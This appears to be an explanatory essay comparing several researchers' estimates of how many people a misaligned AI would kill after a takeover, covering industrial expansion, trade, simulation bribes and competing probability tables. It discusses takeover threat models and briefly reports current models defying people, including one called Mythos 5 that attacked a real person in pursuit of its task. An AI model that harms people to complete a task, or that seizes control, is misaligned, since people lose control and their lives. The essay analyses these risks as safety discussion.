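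A race between AIs could have the same effect. Suppose two AIs start with equal amounts of industry, double them every year, and eventually divide the universe in proportion to what each has. If one pauses its growth for a month to protect people, its share of the universe falls from 50 to 48.6 percent. If they double every month instead, the same pause reduces its share to a third of the universe. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doubts there would be a long conflict, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly.

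The AI might also never get round to saving people. Human organisations are bad at acting on minor priorities that need few resources but are unrelated to their main work, and an AI might be too. Greenblatt thinks this is plausible but unlikely, since an AI running a vast industrial expansion might be better able than people to handle small matters.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt's figures all assume that a takeover has happened. He puts the chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85 percent, counting both concern of its own and the hope of a reward from someone else. He first gives a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would fail for reasons like those above, then lowers it to 15 percent because the AI might care much more than slightly. The chance that a motive exists and is enough is then

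0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72

That leaves a 28 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity. Greenblatt lowers this estimate to about 25 percent, partly because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. He then adds the risk from the other causes.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15 percent | 25 percent chance that a large share of people die |
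| Active wish to kill | 4 percent | 8 percent chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5 percent | About 25 percent of people die on average |

The last row assumes that industrial expansion has not already killed everyone. The extinction figures add up to 24 percent, or about 22 percent if we treat the causes as independent, and Greenblatt rounds the total to 25. In the remaining 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average. The expected share of humanity killed is therefore

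0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51

or about half. This is an average over very different outcomes, so it does not mean that Greenblatt expects half of humanity to die and the other half to live.

The result depends heavily on the 85 percent chance that the AI would care at least a little about people. One reader of Greenblatt's notes found the reasoning sound but could not put that chance above 10 to 15 percent. At 15 percent, the chance that a motive exists and is enough falls to 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.13, and industrial expansion would probably kill most people.

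Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He has since raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35 percent, but has kept his estimate of the chance of something like extinction at about 25 percent.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Levin, who wrote a response to Greenblatt, expects superintelligence to kill either almost no one or almost everyone. Levin gives a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent of people and an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent. The remaining 29 percent covers extinction and futures in which a tiny remnant lives in something like a zoo. These figures include futures in which AI does not take over. If it does, Levin puts expected deaths at about 89 percent of people.

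Levin's figures produce that number if takeovers happen only in the two deadlier groups, and if half of humanity dies on average in the middle one:

(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) ÷ (0.29 + 0.08) = 0.89

This excludes takeovers that kill almost nobody. If such takeovers made up 29 of the 63 percentage points, expected deaths given a takeover would be 0.33 ÷ 0.66, or 50 percent, which is Greenblatt's figure. Much of the apparent gap between the two estimates could therefore come from different assumptions about how often an AI would take power without killing many people.

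Levin doubts that an AI would kill billions of people and leave billions alive. People would fight back as the oceans heated up, and either they would defeat the AI or it would exterminate them to end the threat. Levin also thinks it would be odd for an AI to disarm everyone gently, to its own disadvantage, and then not mind killing billions of them with its factories.

Societies also tend to hold together until they suddenly collapse. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they are full, and an army protects civilians until it loses. Levin compares the result to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few fall in between.

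The point about resistance is the strongest of these, though it matters less if the AI has already disarmed everyone by the time its industry becomes dangerous. The airliner comparison is weaker because passengers all hit the ground together, whereas people live on every continent and many remote islands. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, and the survivors rebuilt their societies, but an AI, unlike a plague, might hunt down survivors.

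Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate its interests as carefully as Greenblatt's argument requires. Levin observes that when current models defy people, they have often lapsed into a delusion or a malicious persona. An AI like that might kill everyone even if doing so badly damaged its own interests, so people would not be safe just because sparing them takes few resources.

### Would the AI care even slightly?

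In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They don't claim certainty, and they compare the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might still perform a miracle.

Much of their case depends on how hard it is to solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend. Soares argues in his 2023 essay that making an AI care a tiny bit about people is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He means care that lasts after the AI has become far more capable and has thought hard about its own aims. A chatbot that behaves kindly today may not care about people in that lasting way.

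*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on the book's website, explains why Yudkowsky and Soares consider this such a small target. They imagine an AI that picks up millions of preferences from its training, including one for "free people getting what they want". The AI might satisfy this preference by granting every wish, even when someone wishes for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. Or it might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals.

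The AI's other preferences would also distort its concern for people. Many people want to preserve nature, but if they had the power, they might remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI that wanted to preserve people would likewise want to alter them.

People survive in several of these examples, though perhaps in a world that nobody would choose. The examples are therefore good reasons to doubt that an AI's slight concern for people would give them a good future, but weaker reasons to expect everyone to die. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't expect the AI to act in any of these ways.

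Training produces messy preferences, which is part of why developers struggle to control them. Christiano thinks this messiness also makes it hard to be confident that an AI would care nothing for the civilisation that built it. He says he could accept a 50 percent chance that it would care a little, but not one as low as 10 percent. Greenblatt thinks an AI could come to respect what existing beings want even if developers did only as much alignment work as was commercially useful.

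But the reader who gave 10 to 15 percent argued that if developers had managed to make an AI care about people, it probably would not have taken over in the first place. The AIs that do take over would therefore mostly be those whose alignment had failed badly. This is a serious objection to the hope that today's training will leave an AI with some kindness. It is less serious if an AI comes to care about people by accident, since that need not depend on how well the developers did their job.

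Existing models offer limited evidence about whether an AI in control would leave people alive. In AISI's replays of the maintainer incident, knowing that an attack would harm a real person did little to restrain Mythos 5. But Mythos 5 would have had to give up its task to stop, whereas an AI in control could spare people by giving up a billionth of its resources.

### A small share of a very large fortune

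An AI with a slight preference for keeping people alive might give them a small share of its resources, or it might give them nothing because it values another use of those resources more. Sparing people looks like a small sacrifice only in the first case. Some of Greenblatt's critics compare the second to buying fruit. If you value peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, you spend your whole fruit budget on peaches, not 99 percent of it. An AI might likewise prefer a world with people to the same world without them, but give up the people for a few more stars.

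Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI can reach a billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, and that it would give up one star to save a thousand people. That is generous by most standards, and it means the AI would give up about 8 million stars to save everyone alive. But a month's delay would lose it one part in 60 billion of the stars it could reach, or about 1.7 billion stars, which is roughly 200 times as many as it would be willing to give up.

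An AI willing to spend a fixed billionth of its resources on people, however much it acquired, could easily absorb the same delay. Greenblatt says he means this kind of concern, and that people often show it. Even someone who wants to do as much good as possible would probably not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. His critics reply that this reluctance may be peculiar to humans, and that an AI that weighed large quantities properly would not share it.

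### Trade and coexistence

An AI that did not care about people might still find them useful. Brennan-Marquez, in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, argues that powerful creatures with conflicting aims usually cooperate with, avoid or ignore one another. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. People could probably wipe out jellyfish but find it easier to swim somewhere else, and people ignore most plankton.

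Brennan-Marquez expects AI to follow the same pattern. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to exterminate people, but also easier to avoid them or work with them, so it is no reason to expect extermination in particular. It would also remove one of the main obstacles to trade between species, the inability to communicate. People might well hire ants to work in narrow spaces if they could talk to them.

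But being ignored is safe only while the powerful party stays out of your habitat. People do plankton little harm by sailing over them, but would do far more by boiling the sea. Brennan-Marquez accepts that human indifference has harmed many rainforest species. An AI whose industry kept doubling would eventually reach the places where people live, so counting the creatures that people currently leave alone probably makes coexistence look too likely.

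Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, makes a more exact case for trade. Thompson's AI gives human welfare no weight. It wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own, so it must either buy the zinc or steal it. If people can punish theft severely enough, it buys. If they can't punish it but can move to a rival AI's territory, it limits its theft so that they don't leave. Even an AI with no rivals spares people if it is patient, because people who stay alive and productive will make more for it to take later. In the model, the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI and people who can neither punish it nor leave.

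After a complete takeover, people could no longer punish the AI and probably could not flee, so its restraint would depend on its patience. Suppose the AI can take goods worth 5 units a year from people indefinitely, or seize everything at once for 60. If it discounts the future by 5 percent a year, the yearly takings are worth 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100, so it lets people live. At 10 percent, they are worth only 50, so it seizes everything.

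Suppose that machines on the same land could produce 8 units a year. If replacing people takes few resources, the machines are the better choice at every discount rate. An AI patient enough not to rob people would therefore still have reason to replace them. Thompson's argument holds only while people produce something that the AI could not get with fewer resources by other means.

People who are optimistic about trade often cite comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his essay on the size of the Sun, Yudkowsky gives the example of two countries that make hotdogs and buns. Trade reduces the labour the efficient country needs to feed itself from 26 hours to 25, and the labour the other country needs from 50 hours to 45.

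But the principle compares trading only with leaving each other alone. It assumes that both sides continue to exist, and it does not guarantee that a worker earns enough to live on. People could end up like the horses that cars replaced, because the sunlight and land that keep a person alive might be worth more to an AI than anything the person could make with them.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people would soon have nothing to offer an AI in control. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they point out that a person and a chess program working together play better than the person alone but worse than the program alone. If an AI wanted a variety of opinions, it could design minds that were much more varied than people's and used less energy. They conclude in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* that an AI would keep people alive and well only if it cared about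 them at least a little.

An AI might also spare people in the hope of a reward from another civilisation. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that civilisations which succeed in building safe superintelligence should simulate others that fail, and give ten real planets to any simulated AI that spares its makers. An AI that had just taken over could not tell whether it was in such a simulation, so it could not rule out the reward.

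Greenblatt argued that an AI might have slight motives to spare people. He later attributed about 60 percent of that case to rewards from others, including aliens the AI might meet, and about 40 percent to the AI's own concern for people. Soares objects that successful civilisations may be very rare and may have better uses for their resources. A reward of ten planets also looks far too small for an AI that values every star, since a month's delay could lose it many more than that. A civilisation could offer more, but would then have less left for the other AIs it hoped to influence.

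### What the disagreement is about

The estimates differ widely, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| View, assuming a takeover | Extinction | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | No separate figure | About a 50 percent chance of billions |
| Greenblatt | About 25 percent | About 50 percent of people on average |
| Levin | About 78 percent, including a tiny remnant in a zoo | About 89 percent of people on average |
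| Yudkowsky and Soares | Overwhelmingly likely | Nearly everyone |

The 78 percent is 0.29 ÷ 0.37, from Levin's figures above.

None of these people thinks human bodies are worth much to an AI. They disagree mainly about what the AI would want. Christiano and Greenblatt think some concern for people could easily arise by accident, survive as the AI grows more capable, and increase with the AI's wealth. Yudkowsky and Soares think most accidental concern would turn into something else, such as a wish for altered humans or for copies that suit the AI better. Soares does not count people as spared if the AI replaces them with improved imitations. He has said he is not highly confident that humanity would get no future at all, and he mentions an alien zoo as one possibility, but he thinks most such futures would first involve something he would call death.

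Soares and Christiano also imagine different kinds of takeover. If one AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful within days, it faces little threat from people or rivals and can leave people alive while giving up very little. Soares expects that kind of takeover, so his pessimism depends almost entirely on the AI not caring whether people live. Christiano gives more weight to weaker AIs that have to fight people or one another. Many people could die in those fights even if every AI involved would have preferred them to live.

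All of these numbers are judgements, because nobody has observed an AI takeover and no experiment has measured what an AI would want once it had nothing to fear. People also revise them easily. One participant in the discussion of Soares's essay gave a 50 percent chance that an AI would kill more than 99 percent of people after a takeover, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill the rest, which makes extinction about 33 percent likely. The same person later said that both outcomes now seemed notably less likely.

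Greenblatt doubts that the exact figure should change what anyone does, since people would lose control of the future either way. Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 percent. Another participant objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so anyone who tells them they will almost certainly die needs good grounds.
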